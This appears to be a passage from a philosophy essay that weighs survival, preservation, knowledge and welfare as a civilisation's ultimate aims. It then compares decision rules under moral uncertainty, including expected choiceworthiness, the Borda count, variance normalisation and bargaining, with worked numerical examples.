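To apply the removal test, we suppose that all of a thing's benefits arrive some other way and ask whether there is still a loss. A runner who would stop if a pill kept her just as fit is running for her health. The test works well for a collector's dress, because a collector who refuses to swap it for an equally pretty and expensive one must care about more than its looks and price. The test's weakness is that we have to think of every benefit. Someone who still feels a loss may have noticed that the thing matters for its own sake, but she may also have overlooked a benefit or just be used to having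 the thing.

The saturation test is to keep adding more of something and ask whether each addition still matters. It is a poor guide to whether something is an end. A town with enough fire engines gains nothing from another, which does suggest that it wanted them only for putting out fires. But friendship is plausibly an end, and few people want five thousand friends. And a civilisation that wanted to calculate as many digits of pi as possible could never have enough resources, though they are only a means. The test is more useful for finding out whether a civilisation could sensibly make something its only aim and pursue ever more of it.

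All these tests rely on somebody's reaction to an imagined case. A man who feels no loss when he imagines the dress burning hasn't done the test wrong, and repeating it won't change his mind. A positive result therefore supports an aim only for people who react the same way. A negative result is often more useful, because it can show a person that, by her own standards, she wanted something only as a means.

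### Whether survival is more than a means

Many people think human extinction would be terrible for some reason beyond the deaths of billions. Mogensen notes in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that billions of people will die anyway, many of them horribly and too early, and that the key difference from extinction seems to be that others will survive them. In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, Torres (2025) sorts opinions about this into three groups. Equivalence views hold that extinction is only as bad as the dying it involves, and pro-extinctionist views hold that the world would be better without us. Further-loss views hold that the world loses something beyond the lives of those who die, which must be true if survival is to be a final aim.

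Survival by itself is a weak candidate for an ultimate aim. If people ate, slept and reproduced for a million years without any love, curiosity or enjoyment, it would be hard to say what the second half-million years added to the first. The long history looks worthwhile if we add love and curiosity, but then we are no longer testing survival by itself.

The removal test is more favourable. Suppose humanity dies out painlessly, and somewhere far away an unrelated species goes on to live exactly as many happy lives as humans would have lived. In *On the survival of humanity*, Frick (2017) contrasts two reasons for wanting humanity to last. The first is that we should maximise the number of happy lives, other things being equal, in which case the other species fully makes up for our absence. The second is that humanity itself has final value, as great works of art and wonders of nature do, and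 that trying to sustain it is the appropriate response to that value. On this second view, replacing humanity does involve a loss, and a population of ten billion need not be better than one billion, since humanity continues in either case.

The comparison with art and nature will appeal to people who would regret a beetle's extinction even if another insect filled its role in the forest equally well. People who think that only the happiness of individuals matters will say that Frick has merely attributed to humanity a kind of value they reject.

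The American philosopher Samuel Scheffler tries to start from something more people share. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013) he asks readers to imagine that they will live to a normal age, but that an asteroid will destroy the earth thirty days after they die. He expects that many of their projects would seem less worthwhile to them. A scientist looking for a cure that may take a century would have an obvious reason to stop, but Scheffler thinks even writing a novel or studying history might lose some of its point. In another version, taken from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, everyone becomes infertile, and he still expects widespread despair even though humanity would die out without anybody dying early.

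If he is right, people who have never thought about the distant future already depend on others living after them. This is a good argument to put to a choir or a university, but it makes survival a condition for valuing other things, not clearly an end in itself. It may also support long-run survival less than it seems to, because most people know that humanity will end one day and still carry on with their work. They may need successors for some centuries, but not forever.

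The philosopher Toby Handfield likewise argues that the main reasons for prolonging the species are partial ones, which come from the attachments and projects of its last few generations. He thinks impartial reasons will probably eventually favour a quicker end, so our descendants may face a tragic conflict between the two.

A drafter who wants to justify her aim to each person separately will also struggle to defend survival as an end in itself. Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, considers four reasons why extinction would be wrong: it would prevent millions of births, end rational life and civilisation, bring suffering or death to existing people, and traumatise them. She argues that only the suffering, deaths and traumas count for a contractualist, roughly someone who holds that an act is wrong if one cannot justify it to the people it affects. On her view,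 people who never exist have no complaint, and the end of civilisation does not in itself wrong anyone. A contractualist could count the despair that Scheffler describes as a trauma, but she would then be protecting people from despair rather than pursuing survival for its own sake.

### Jonas's duty to continue

The philosopher Hans Jonas thought that humanity had a duty to continue, whatever people felt about it. Jonas (1972) begins *Technology and Responsibility* with a chorus from Sophocles in which men wear away at the Earth with their ploughs every year but never tire her. He argues that while human power was that small, nature could look after itself, and ethics could deal with people who were alive at the same time. The effects of modern technology accumulate, spread across the planet and cannot be reversed. People now have power over whether later generations will exist at all, whereas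 earlier moral rules took their existence for granted.

Jonas argues that people now alive have more than a prudential reason to protect nature. All future mankind depends on it, and he holds that their duty to ensure mankind's survival goes beyond prudence.

This explains why a duty to survive would become urgent in an age of powerful technology, but not why there is such a duty. Jonas later answers that anyone who has responsibility must make sure that others can have it in future, so that it does not vanish from the world. Tiarsmith (2013), in *On the Outcry of Mute Things*, considers Jonas's argument untenable but tries to repair it. He argues that nobody can hold an ethical principle supreme while being indifferent to whether it continues to exist, so any binding principle must include an obligation to preserve its own preconditions, which include people. He adds that if we owe future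 generations a decent world but do not owe anybody their existence, we could escape the obligation by ruining the world so thoroughly that nobody is born.

The paradox is a good objection to theories that assume there will be future people. The repair is less convincing, because many obligations don't require us to ensure that there will always be someone to benefit from them. A woman who keeps a dog must feed it, but she needn't ensure that there will always be dogs. Tiarsmith could answer that people have the duties, whereas dogs only benefit from them. But if nobody is left, nobody is neglecting a duty. The argument will mostly persuade people who already think that a world without morality would be missing something.

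### Worthless survivors and unrecognisable ones

If survival were a civilisation's only final aim, lasting ten million years as a prison in which even the guards are miserable would count as success. Jonas avoids this conclusion because the principle in his book *The Imperative of Responsibility* requires our actions to be compatible with "the permanence of genuine human life". According to transnational.live's *The Imperative of Responsibility* (2023), "genuine" means protecting the autonomy, dignity, integrity and vulnerability of future humanity. Theis (2019), in *Hans Jonas’ Ethik der Verantwortung*, translates the phrase as "true life on earth".

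Either adjective excludes the prison, but a critic can say that the real aims are autonomy and dignity, and that survival is only a means to them. However, a thing can be good for its own sake and still be good only under certain conditions, as Korsgaard thinks happiness is good only for those who deserve it. Decent lives might likewise be a condition of survival's value without being what survival is for. The removal test can separate these possibilities. If equally decent lives somewhere else would make up for our disappearance, survival was only a means to decent lives; otherwise, it is one end among others.

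It is also unclear what has to survive. Each generation might accept the next as its heir, even though the first would have been appalled by the tenth. If the founders decide who counts as an heir, the aim of survival rules out much moral progress, because slave-owners might disown descendants who free the slaves. If each generation decides for itself, nearly anything can count as survival, as long as the changes come slowly.

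The same difficulty arises for humanity as a whole. *‘Humanity’*, a paper on the value and extinction of humanity, notes that Frick himself gives no positive account of what humanity's survival would consist in. The paper suggests that few people use the word to mean all living humans. They seem to mean something more like a corporation, which exists independently of its members, and many definitions of humanity already include some of the reasons for valuing it. A drafter could list the features that have to continue, such as self-government or a memory of the past. But she would be choosing them because she values them, so her aim would be as much about preservation as survival.

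### Cohen's case for keeping what exists

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen defended a bias towards keeping valuable things even when one could replace them with something more valuable. In *Rescuing conservatism*, Cohen (2011) distinguishes valuing a thing as the particular valuable thing it is from valuing it because of one's relationship to it. He also considers, more briefly, the idea that people should accept some things as given rather than try to shape everything.

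Cohen's argument is about how to respond to value. Suppose a city happily destroys a fine statue because a sculptor needs the stone to make a slightly better one. Cohen thinks the city treats the old statue as a mere vessel of beauty, as one might treat a bottle as a vessel of wine. If the city cared about the statue itself, it would have a reason to refuse, though a much better statue might outweigh that reason.

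Replacement is already a removal test, since the new object supplies all the value of the old one and more. Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, points out that in the biblical story of Job, God lets Satan kill Job's family, then gives Job ten more children and twice as many animals as before. Hardly anyone thinks that the new children make up for the old ones, whereas nobody has a reason to regret swapping one ten-dollar note for another.

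Nebel agrees with Cohen that people should care about valuable things and not only about the value in them, but denies that this makes every replacement wrong. If you lose one of Diana's dresses while acquiring another that is just as valuable in the same way, you may care about the dresses themselves and still have no special reason for regret.

He also gives cases in which Cohen's principle seems to protect too much. Nobody has a reason to make a sandcastle last forever. Someone enjoying a pleasant sensation should switch to an even better one if she can. Suppose that All Souls, Cohen's old college in Oxford, became a Christian rock label and a venue for children's parties. If the changed college still had some value, the principle would count in favour of keeping the changed college, but not of restoring the one Cohen loved. This matters to any civilisation with a history of conquest,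 because its existing buildings often stand where somebody destroyed earlier ones.

### The arithmetic of a bias towards the existing

It also matters how one explains the bias. One could say that a thing has some additional value just because it exists. Bader, in *Finding Oneself in the Other*, a review of the book that contains Cohen's essay, shows where this leads. Call the additional value of a thing *x* Δ(*x*). A replacement *y* is then worth having only if

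*y* − *x* > Δ(*x*)

Suppose a city has a mural worth 10, and any existing mural is worth an extra 3 because it exists. The city should not replace it with one worth 12, but should replace it with one worth 14. However, the new mural will also exist once it is painted. If its extra value counts from the start, the mural worth 12 will be worth 15, against 13 for the old one, and the bias towards existing things no longer protects anything. If the extra value counts only afterwards, the city should regret switching to the mural worth 12 in advance and be glad of it later.

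The city can also get stuck with a worse mural. If it mistakenly chooses the mural worth 12, that mural now counts for 15, so the city should keep it and reject the one worth 14, even though the one worth 14 was originally the best choice.

Bader then asks whether existing bad things should get an additional disvalue. If a city's prison is worth −10 but counts as −13 because it exists, replacing it with one worth −12 looks like an improvement. Once built, the new prison counts as −15, so replacing it with one worth −14 also looks like an improvement. The city could keep making its prisons worse while approving of every step.

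Bader suggests that existing things have a status that people should respect, and not extra value to add up. Nebel develops a view of this kind, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Some things are worth caring about for their own sake.
2. We have reason to want things to go well for them.
3. It is often better for such a thing to continue than to end.
4. It is never better for a thing to come into existence than never to exist, since otherwise there would have been nothing for which non-existence was worse.
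5. So we have a reason to preserve the existing thing, and this reason is not matched by a reason to create its replacement.

This argument fits Nebel's earlier cases well. Lasting forever may not be good for a sandcastle, and a pleasant sensation is good for the person who has it but has no good of its own. The argument also gives nobody a reason to preserve the Nazi Party, because the party is not worth caring about for its own sake. The third step, which is the doubtful one for a drafter, is clearly true of people. Nebel thinks it is also true of sculptures and ecosystems, but he accepts that reasonable people may disagree. If only sentient beings can be better or worse off, the argument gives a reason to preserve Job's children but not the cathedral.

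### Status quo bias and accidents of history

In 1985, Coca-Cola replaced its original drink with a sweeter one that people had preferred in blind tastings, but customers objected to losing the old one. Psychologists call this status quo bias, the tendency to prefer something because it is how things already are. A drafter who feels that her civilisation should keep its old cities may have the same bias.

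Bostrom and Ord proposed the reversal test. Someone who opposes raising human intelligence, for example, should say whether he would support lowering it. If he opposes both, he should explain why the present level is best. The disruption of changing it or uncertainty about the result would be a good reason. If he has no good reason, he is probably biased.

Nebel argues that Cohen's principle gives another reason to favour the present level of intelligence. If existing valuable things deserve some loyalty, some preference for that level is rational, because changing it in either direction might damage an existing way of life. This preference may still not outweigh the benefits of greater intelligence. Nebel acknowledges that he offers no new argument for the principle, so his defence of the bias works only for people who accept it, and others will see the loyalty itself as the bias. He also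 argues that critics who think rationality depends only on preferences have no good grounds for calling the bias irrational, because they deny that there are reasons for preferring one outcome for its own sake.

Another objection is that much of what exists is there by accident. If a fire had spread to a different street, the city would now be protecting different houses. Nebel considers a country that drives on the left because of an arbitrary decision long ago. He agrees that habit alone seems a weak reason to keep the rule, but argues that an arbitrary origin doesn't prove there is no reason to keep something today. Parents have reason to value their children, for example, even though countless accidents led to those children being born.

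People may even value the accidents themselves. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, argues that many of Cohen's cases can be explained without a special bias, because a thing's historical significance can be a source of final value. On this view, a slightly better copy of an ancient wall is worse to have than the original, because no battle took place at the copy.

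Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, relies on psychology instead. People become attached to things that are part of their lives, even things of fairly neutral value, and breaking these attachments is painful. This explains why someone would keep an ugly family clock. But this account makes preservation partly a way of avoiding pain, and it gives little reason to protect a wilderness nobody has visited. It also means that a conqueror's statue could acquire a claim to preservation as people grow fond of it.

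The saturation test counts against preservation as the only aim, because a civilisation that kept every building would soon have nowhere to build. Cohen did not propose anything like this, but a drafter who asks for "preservation" still needs to say how much minor things count. If everything that exists gets a fixed bonus of 3, ten huts worth 1 each would count for 40 in total, more than a cathedral worth 20, which would count for 23. If the bonus instead rises steeply with value, one cathedral could outweigh a district of houses with a higher total value.

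### The case for knowledge

In *The Right and the Good* (1930), W. D. Ross compares two states of the universe with equal amounts of virtue and pleasure, distributed in the same way. In one of them, people understand the nature and laws of the universe far better. Ross thinks nobody could doubt that this state is better. Like the removal test, the comparison sets aside the pleasure people get from learning. But Sidgwick, who thought only desirable consciousness was good in itself, would presumably have doubted it, and Ross has no further argument to offer him.

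The isolation test is awkward to apply to knowledge because knowledge needs someone to have it, and a mind alone in an empty universe could understand only itself.

In a more demanding removal test, a civilisation owns a machine that answers every practical question, so nobody needs to understand anything to stay healthy and rich. The physicist David Deutsch discusses a more limited device in *The Fabric of Reality* (1997), an oracle that predicts the result of any experiment but explains nothing. He argues that people would still need explanations. The oracle could tell engineers that a spaceship would explode, but they would have to understand why to design a better one. That need is partly practical, and the practical part disappears if the machine designs the spaceship too. Some people would then see no further need for physics, but anyone who still wanted to know how the spaceship flies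 would value knowledge as an end.

The philosopher Thomas Hurka tries to support that reaction with a theory. Perfectionists hold that a good life develops human nature, and in *Perfectionism* (1993) Hurka counts the ability to form rational beliefs as part of that nature. He looks for properties that are essential to humans as living things, which avoids Aristotle's difficulty with activities that only humans carry out. Stockpiling bombs may be distinctively human, but a person who never does it is no less human. Still, someone can accept that reasoning is essential to her and ask why she should do more of it. Hurka's theory fits the judgement that knowledge is good into a wider account of the good life, but it probably won't persuade someone who doesn't already share that judgement.

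Hurka gives more weight to beliefs that are general and explain many others, so trivial knowledge counts for little. The law of gravitation explains tides, orbits and falling apples, whereas the number of grains of sand on a beach explains almost nothing. On this view, more knowledge would soon add little value if it consisted of isolated facts, but perhaps not if it consisted of explanations.

Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that explanations can improve without limit, and that each solution reveals better problems. This makes knowledge an unusually durable aim, since a civilisation that pursued it would never finish. But being endless does not make an aim worth pursuing, since calculating the digits of pi is endless too.

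Harmful knowledge is a different problem. A recipe for making nerve gas from kitchen supplies might teach people some interesting chemistry. Someone can think the chemistry is good in itself but outweighed by the danger only if they also value something besides knowledge. A civilisation whose sole aim was knowledge could object to the recipe only because the people it killed could make no more discoveries. Jonas takes a more guarded view. He calls knowledge a prime duty because people need to foresee what their technology will do, and adds that they must also recognise their ignorance, since their power to act grows faster than their power to predict.

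### Garcia's expanding awareness

*The Moral Society* (Garcia, 1971) may be the most ambitious attempt to connect knowledge with survival. John David Garcia denied that survival was an end in itself and thought that ultimate goals had no basis in logic, so that life has only the meaning people choose to give it. He nevertheless argued that only one ultimate goal, the continued expansion of awareness, is compatible with human survival. By awareness he meant the ability to predict and control one's whole environment, including oneself.

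Garcia believed that every human desire was a form of the desire for happiness or for awareness. In the past, people who wanted to be happy had to become aware, because animals, rivals and the weather endangered those who did not. He thought automation would soon let everyone be happy without understanding anything, and that people would come to depend on technology they could neither repair nor control. He predicted that harmful mutations would then spread until humanity was too degenerate to survive a breakdown. He also blamed the pursuit of happiness for war, pollution and overpopulation. His remedy was to choose awareness as an end in itself, which he expected to bring happiness as well.

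The worry about dependence on machines is reasonable. The genetic part of the argument is much weaker, because a population can forget within a generation how its machines work, without any change in its genes, and can learn again by opening schools. Garcia was also wrong to think a completely automated society might be possible within twenty years.

Even if Garcia was right about the danger, his argument for awareness is that it prevents extinction. If a perfectly reliable machine could protect humanity forever, the argument would give nobody a reason to go on learning. Garcia could reply that people will not learn enough unless they love learning for its own sake, which resembles Schmidtz's explanation of how someone can have a reason to acquire a final end. This is plausible, but it doesn't show that awareness is the only goal that would work. A people who simply wanted to survive and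 studied whatever threatened them might do just as well.

Another problem with Garcia's definition of awareness as prediction and control is that a secret police force able to predict and control everyone would have a great deal of awareness, although he wanted people to expand the awareness of others as well as their own. He also held that every quantum of knowledge is equal in value, so a count of sand grains matters as much as a law of nature. He softened this by saying that what matters is how people arrange their knowledge, and he thought knowing about many parts of the world helped people predict more than knowing a great deal about one.

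### Welfare and longer lists of goods

Garcia said the moral question was whether happiness without awareness is good. Many philosophers would say it is, and that a civilisation should aim at welfare, meaning how well life goes for those who live it. Welfare seems more valuable than the other candidates when each is considered on its own. Adding a single contented creature to an empty universe seems to make it better, and adding one in agony seems to make it worse.

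If welfare is only pleasant experience, however, it faces a removal test of its own. Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked while they floated in a tank. Many people say they would refuse to enter it, so they seem to want something besides pleasant experience. But they may just be attached to their present lives, since some of them might choose to stay if they learned that they had been in the machine all along.

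Aiming at the greatest total welfare also makes people replaceable. Nebel notes that classical utilitarians believe we can be morally required to end one worthwhile life to create another. Anyone who recoils from this has some of the loyalty to particular things that Cohen described.

Other philosophers combine several ends. W. D. Ross listed virtue, pleasure, knowledge and the distribution of pleasure according to virtue. Such a list includes concerns missing from the four candidates of survival, preservation, knowledge and power. None of the four directly includes justice or kindness, and a civilisation could excel at all of them while most of its people were wretched. They also leave out animal suffering, except perhaps where people preserve a habitat. Jonas thought it at least reasonable to ask whether the living world has a moral claim on people for its own sake.

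| Aim | What a civilisation could lack even if it fully achieved the aim |
|---|---|
| Survival | Happiness, art, or any resemblance to its founders |
| Preservation | New works and discoveries, and room for later generations to make their own |
| Knowledge | Kindness, and a decent life for people who are not scholars |
| Power | Anything it wanted to do with its power |
| Welfare, as pleasant experience | Contact with reality, and every particular thing it now loves |
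| A list of general goods | Its own people and works, if others could supply the same goods |

Most lists of ultimate ends name kinds of good that any civilisation could provide, such as knowledge and pleasure, and leave out particular things. If another people replaced ours and had more of everything on the list, the list alone would give us no reason for regret. Survival and preservation do give such a reason, but only to people who care about this civilisation or these things in particular. A drafter could add both to her list, but she would then have more ends than any single test can rank, and her readers would probably disagree about how much each counts.

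## Weighing rival aims when it is uncertain which is right

A drafter who has tested survival, preservation, knowledge and power may still be unsure which of them her civilisation should ultimately pursue. Tarsney gives several reasons why such doubt is hard to avoid. Thoughtful people have argued about basic moral questions for centuries without reaching agreement. Many societies once accepted slavery and the abandonment of unwanted infants, so our descendants will probably find some of our convictions absurd. People are also overconfident wherever psychologists can test this. When asked for a range they are 90% sure contains the right answer, they give one that excludes it far more than 10% of the time.

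Suppose the drafter is 40% confident that survival is the right aim and 20% confident in each of the others. (Power seems to be only a means, but she isn't certain of that.) She must choose among three programmes. "Expand" means settling new worlds and building up industry as fast as possible. "Secure and study", or Secure for short, means growing slowly while reducing the main dangers and paying for research. "Conserve" means protecting existing cities, languages and forests and giving up most new technology. For each aim, she scores how choiceworthy each programme would be if that aim were the right one.

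| | Survival (40%) | Knowledge (20%) | Power (20%) | Preservation (20%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expand | 4 | 9 | 10 | 1 |
| Secure | 8 | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| Conserve | 7 | 2 | 1 | 10 |

If someone puts the chance that an aim is right at 40%, it isn't obvious what the 40% measures. If moral realism is true, it can express her confidence in a moral fact. If not, it might be her guess at how likely she would be to value that aim if she were perfectly wise and informed. *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, an online essay, warns that there may be no single answer to what she would value, since she could end up with different values depending on the order in which she met the arguments. She would then have to decide some of what she values, and reflection could not show whether 40% was too high.

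### Acting on the likeliest view

The simplest rule is to act on whichever view one finds most likely to be right. The drafter finds survival the most likely, so she would choose Secure. She does not need to decide how a point of survival compares with a point of knowledge.

The result depends on how she divides up the views. Survival might mean that the species lasts, that its institutions last, or that some accepted successor does. If she splits her 40% for survival equally between these, each gets about 13%, and knowledge, power and preservation become her joint favourites at 20% each. None of those three favours Secure, so under the rule she must now reject it, although she has learned nothing against it.

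In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord discuss a reply by Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, who defend the rule of following one's favourite theory. Gustafsson and Torpman count two views as versions of one theory only if a person is certain never to face a choice on which the two differ. By that standard, almost everyone's favourite theory has a tiny share of their confidence. MacAskill and colleagues imagine someone who gives 2% to utilitarianism and 1% to each of 98 slightly different views that favour the worst off. Under the rule, she should follow utilitarianism even when all 98 other views forbid what it recommends.

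She could instead choose the programme most likely to be best. Splitting survival into three no longer matters, but Expand and Secure now tie at 40%, even though Expand comes last on survival and preservation and Secure never comes last. This rule also leaves out how much is at stake. Under it, someone who is 51% confident that an act is fine and 49% confident that it is gravely wrong should go ahead, even when the alternative is at worst slightly wrong.

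### Adding up the scores

To take account of the stakes, the drafter can compare the programmes by their expected choiceworthiness, as the council did with its observatory and its vault:

- Expand: 0.4 × 4 + 0.2 × 9 + 0.2 × 10 + 0.2 × 1 = 5.6
- Secure: 0.4 × 8 + 0.2 × 7 + 0.2 × 5 + 0.2 × 6 = 6.8
- Conserve: 0.4 × 7 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 5.4

Secure again ranks first. MacAskill and colleagues defend this rule by analogy with uncertainty about ordinary facts, which most decision theorists handle in the same way. We can assign a probability to a moral theory even if it is necessarily true or necessarily false, just as we can to a mathematical claim. Someone who has not worked out the thousandth digit of pi should still be willing to pay up to ten cents for a bet that pays a dollar if the digit is a 7.

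The rule can recommend an option that is wrong on every view. In one case, Susan is unsure whether the welfare of chimpanzees matters. Two of her options are each permissible on one view and extremely wrong on the other, while a third is slightly wrong on both. The third seems the right choice, even though she is certain it is not the best.

### Whether the views share a scale

Now suppose that the drafter's assistant scores knowledge out of 100, giving scores of 90, 70 and 20. The expected scores become 21.8 for Expand, 19.4 for Secure and 9.0 for Conserve. Expand comes first, although the ranking of the programmes under each view is unchanged.

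Multiplying the column by ten could be a change of units, like measuring a road in feet rather than yards, in which case the switch to Expand is a mistake. It could also be a claim that knowledge matters ten times as much as she had thought, in which case the switch may be right. The numbers are the same either way, and someone certain that knowledge is the only aim would have no reason to prefer one column to the other.

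MacAskill and colleagues show that using something two views both value as a common measure can fail, even when the views are closely related. Utilitarians count every additional year of happy life equally, while prioritarians give more weight to people who have had less. Both hold that saving two similar people is twice as good as saving one, so one might set the value of saving a life as equal on both views. Suppose a drug gives someone nine more years, and the prioritarian measures a life by the square root of its length. For a patient aged 16, the gain is 9 on the utilitarian scale and √25 − √16 = 1 on the prioritarian scale. For a patient aged 64, the utilitarian gain is still 9, but the prioritarian gain is only √73 − √64, or about 0.5. The exchange rate between the views therefore depends on which patient one chooses.

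MacAskill and colleagues nevertheless think that many theories share a scale that is independent of each of them. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, points out that, if so, every amplified version of a view is a separate theory. The drafter would then have to divide her confidence between "knowledge" and "knowledge, but ten times as important", and it is hard to see how she could, since the two rank all options the same way and are equally simple.

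Makins, in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, suggests that the drafter ask how much she would want an option if a theory were true, rather than how much value the theory gives it. All the scores then measure the strength of her own desires, so the assistant's units are no longer needed. This is attractive, but it makes the result depend on how easily each idea moves her. A person with little imagination might barely want to prevent a catastrophe, even when supposing that it would be the worst thing possible.

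Some views may have no scale to compare. MacAskill and colleagues think this is plausibly true of Kant's ethics, on which murder is worse than lying and lying is worse than failing to help, but there is no answer to how much worse. A preservationist might likewise rank the loss of a language above the loss of a cathedral without being able to say by how much. The preservationist could then put the options in order but not score them, so the 10, 6 and 1 in the preservation column would be invented and the sum should be left undefined, as it may have to be with nihilism.

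### Rankings and equal say

The Borda rule, borrowed from voting theory, uses only the order in which each view ranks the programmes. Under each view, a programme gets one point for every programme ranked below it. The drafter then weights those points by her confidence in that view.

| | Survival | Knowledge | Power | Preservation | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expand | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.8 |
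| Secure | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.4 |
| Conserve | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.8 |

Secure wins, and would still win if she multiplied the knowledge scores by ten, because their order would stay the same. MacAskill and colleagues prefer Borda to voting systems that always elect an option that would beat each rival head to head. Under those systems, unlike under Borda, becoming more confident in a view can lead someone to switch to an option that is worse on that view.

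Tarsney (2019), in *Normative uncertainty and social choice*, objects that the Borda count seems to turn rankings into quantities implicitly. It treats every step down a ranking as equally large, which is a bad guess when we know the sizes. MacAskill and colleagues give an example in which one view scores three options at 10, 9 and 0 and another scores them at 0, 90 and 100. If we are equally confident in both views, the Borda count produces a three-way tie, although the second option is nearly the best on each view.

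The rule can also be manipulated. Suppose an official who likes Conserve replaces it with five versions, each slightly worse than the last on every view. On preservation, the best version is now five places above Secure, while on the other views Secure is still only one place above it. The best version of Conserve now totals 4.8 and Secure 4.6, so Conserve wins.

If each view's scores show how much better one option is than another, the drafter can keep the relative sizes of those differences and put the scores on a common scale. Ted Lockhart proposed treating the best option as equally good on every view and the worst as equally bad. MacAskill and colleagues prefer to equalise the variance, which measures how widely the scores spread around their average. They think this best captures the idea that views with equal credence should have equal influence.

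For survival, the average score is 6.33, so Expand is 2.33 below it, Secure 1.67 above and Conserve 0.67 above. The average of the squares of these differences is 2.89, and its square root, the standard deviation, is 1.70. Dividing the differences by 1.70 gives the first column below, and the other columns are calculated the same way.

| | Survival | Knowledge | Power | Preservation | Weighted total |
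|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expand | −1.37 | 1.02 | 1.27 | −1.27 | −0.35 |
| Secure | 0.98 | 0.34 | −0.09 | 0.09 | 0.46 |
| Conserve | 0.39 | −1.36 | −1.18 | 1.18 | −0.11 |

Secure wins comfortably. If the drafter uses the assistant's scores instead, the average for knowledge rises from 6 to 60 and the standard deviation from 2.94 to 29.4. Expand is then 30 above the average instead of 3, but this is still 1.02 standard deviations, so the table does not change.

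But equal influence is not always desirable. Baker imagines someone with equal confidence in Peter Singer's demanding ethics of helping the poor and in Dudeism, a half-serious religion that advises everyone to take it easy. A great deal is at stake on Singer's view and hardly anything on Dudeism, yet normalisation gives them the same influence. If knowledge really were ten times as important as the other aims, variance normalisation would remove that difference too.

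An option that nobody would choose can also change the result. Suppose there is a fourth programme, Disarm, which scores −100 on survival and 6, 5 and 6 on knowledge, power and preservation. The standard deviation for survival rises from 1.7 to 46, so the difference of 4 between Secure and Expand on that view now counts for almost nothing. Expand now beats Secure, although neither programme's scores have changed. The drafter could avoid this by measuring the spread over every choice her civilisation might ever face, but hardly anyone could make that calculation.

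Leicht (2023) proposes dividing the same fixed number of points among the options under each view. If little is at stake on a view, its points would be spread almost evenly, so it would have less influence. On the drafter's scores, this method also favours Secure, with about 38% of the points against 32% for Expand and 30% for Conserve. However, the method seems to need a meaningful zero. Adding 100 to every knowledge score leaves the gaps between programmes unchanged, but it makes the shares under the knowledge view nearly equal and so removes most of that view's influence.

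### Bargaining between views

Another approach is to imagine representatives of each view negotiating. In a moral parliament, each view has delegates in proportion to one's confidence in it, and the delegates debate and bargain over what to do. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, prefer to imagine a market, where each view has a representative who owns a corresponding share of the resources and may spend it or trade.

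If the drafter's civilisation could divide its budget and nobody made a deal, it would spend 40% on Secure, 40% on Expand and 20% on Conserve. Some large philanthropists split their donations in roughly this way. Maximising expected choiceworthiness rarely leads to such a split. In an example from Kaczmarek and colleagues, a donor is 60% confident in a view on which deworming is five times as choiceworthy per dollar as soup kitchens, and 40% confident in a view on which the reverse is true. To maximise expected choiceworthiness, she would have to give everything to deworming.

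Deals become important when separate spending would cancel out. Suppose a donor is torn between a view on which it is good to create happy people and one on which it is wrong to create anyone. One representative would pay for fertility treatment and the other for contraception, leaving the world as it was. Both think malaria nets do some good, so each does better if they agree to buy nets. To choose between possible deals, Kaczmarek and colleagues use a solution by the mathematician John Nash, which maximises the product of the two gains:

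(*V*₁(deal) − *V*₁(no deal)) × (*V*₂(deal) − *V*₂(no deal))

If spending everything on nets is worth 3 on each view and having no deal is worth 0, the product of the two views' gains is 9. Multiplying one view's scores by ten would raise this to 90, but it would also multiply the product for every other deal by ten, so the choice of deal doesn't depend on the units.

When a choice is all or nothing, each representative instead gets a lottery ticket with a matching chance of making it, and they can strike deals before the draw. In the drafter's case, Secure and Expand would each have a 40% chance and Conserve 20%. Power's representative would not agree to guarantee Secure, because the draw is worth 6.2 to her (0.4 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 + 0.2 × 1) and Secure only 5. The power and preservation scores add up to 11 for every programme, so any deal that helps one of those two representatives hurts the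 other, and both will accept only deals that leave their expected scores unchanged. If the representatives can bargain over the odds, the best such deal for the other two is a 76% chance of Secure and a 24% chance of Expand. It raises the expected score on survival from 6.2 to 7.0 and on knowledge from 6.8 to 7.5.

Many people would think it absurd to choose a civilisation's aim by lottery. Kaczmarek and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether randomising is acceptable, and offer a version in which one simply takes the option the lottery would be most likely to select. After this deal, that option would be Secure.

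The outcome of bargaining can also depend on how many decisions one considers together. Kaczmarek and colleagues discuss a case by Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt in which Jenny must either kill one person or let two die, and must give money either to homeless people or to reducing the risk of extinction. She is equally confident in a utilitarian view, which gives far more weight to the decision about money, and a common-sense view, which gives far more weight to not killing. If representatives of the two views bargain over both decisions together, each gives way on the decision that matters less to its view, so Jenny kills nobody and funds work on extinction. If they take the decisions separately, they have nothing to trade, and each decision is a coin toss. Kaczmarek and colleagues answer that one should bargain over whatever plans one can decide on now. This works for Jenny, but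 it leaves the drafter of a constitution a good deal of freedom, because a constitution can settle one matter or hundreds.

It is also unclear why a single drafter should be fair to each of the views she is unsure about. A compromise between citizens who disagree treats them with respect, but views are not people, and the drafter wrongs nobody by ignoring a false one. Kaczmarek and colleagues find it more natural to look for a good compromise between moral theories than for a good gamble. That seems right for a divided public, but less so for one person trying to find out what is worth doing.

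### Unlikely views with enormous stakes

A rule is fanatical if it lets a very unlikely possibility decide the choice because so much would be at stake. Expected choiceworthiness is fanatical. Suppose the drafter gives one chance in a million to a sect's belief that the old shrines hold the universe together, which would make Conserve worth 10 million and the other programmes nothing. This adds 10 to Conserve's total (0.000001 × 10,000,000), raising it from 5.4 to 15.4. If the sect thought Conserve infinitely valuable, even one chance in a trillion would be enough to decide the choice. If the drafter also gave any chance to a rival sect's belief that Conserve is infinitely bad, the total would be undefined.

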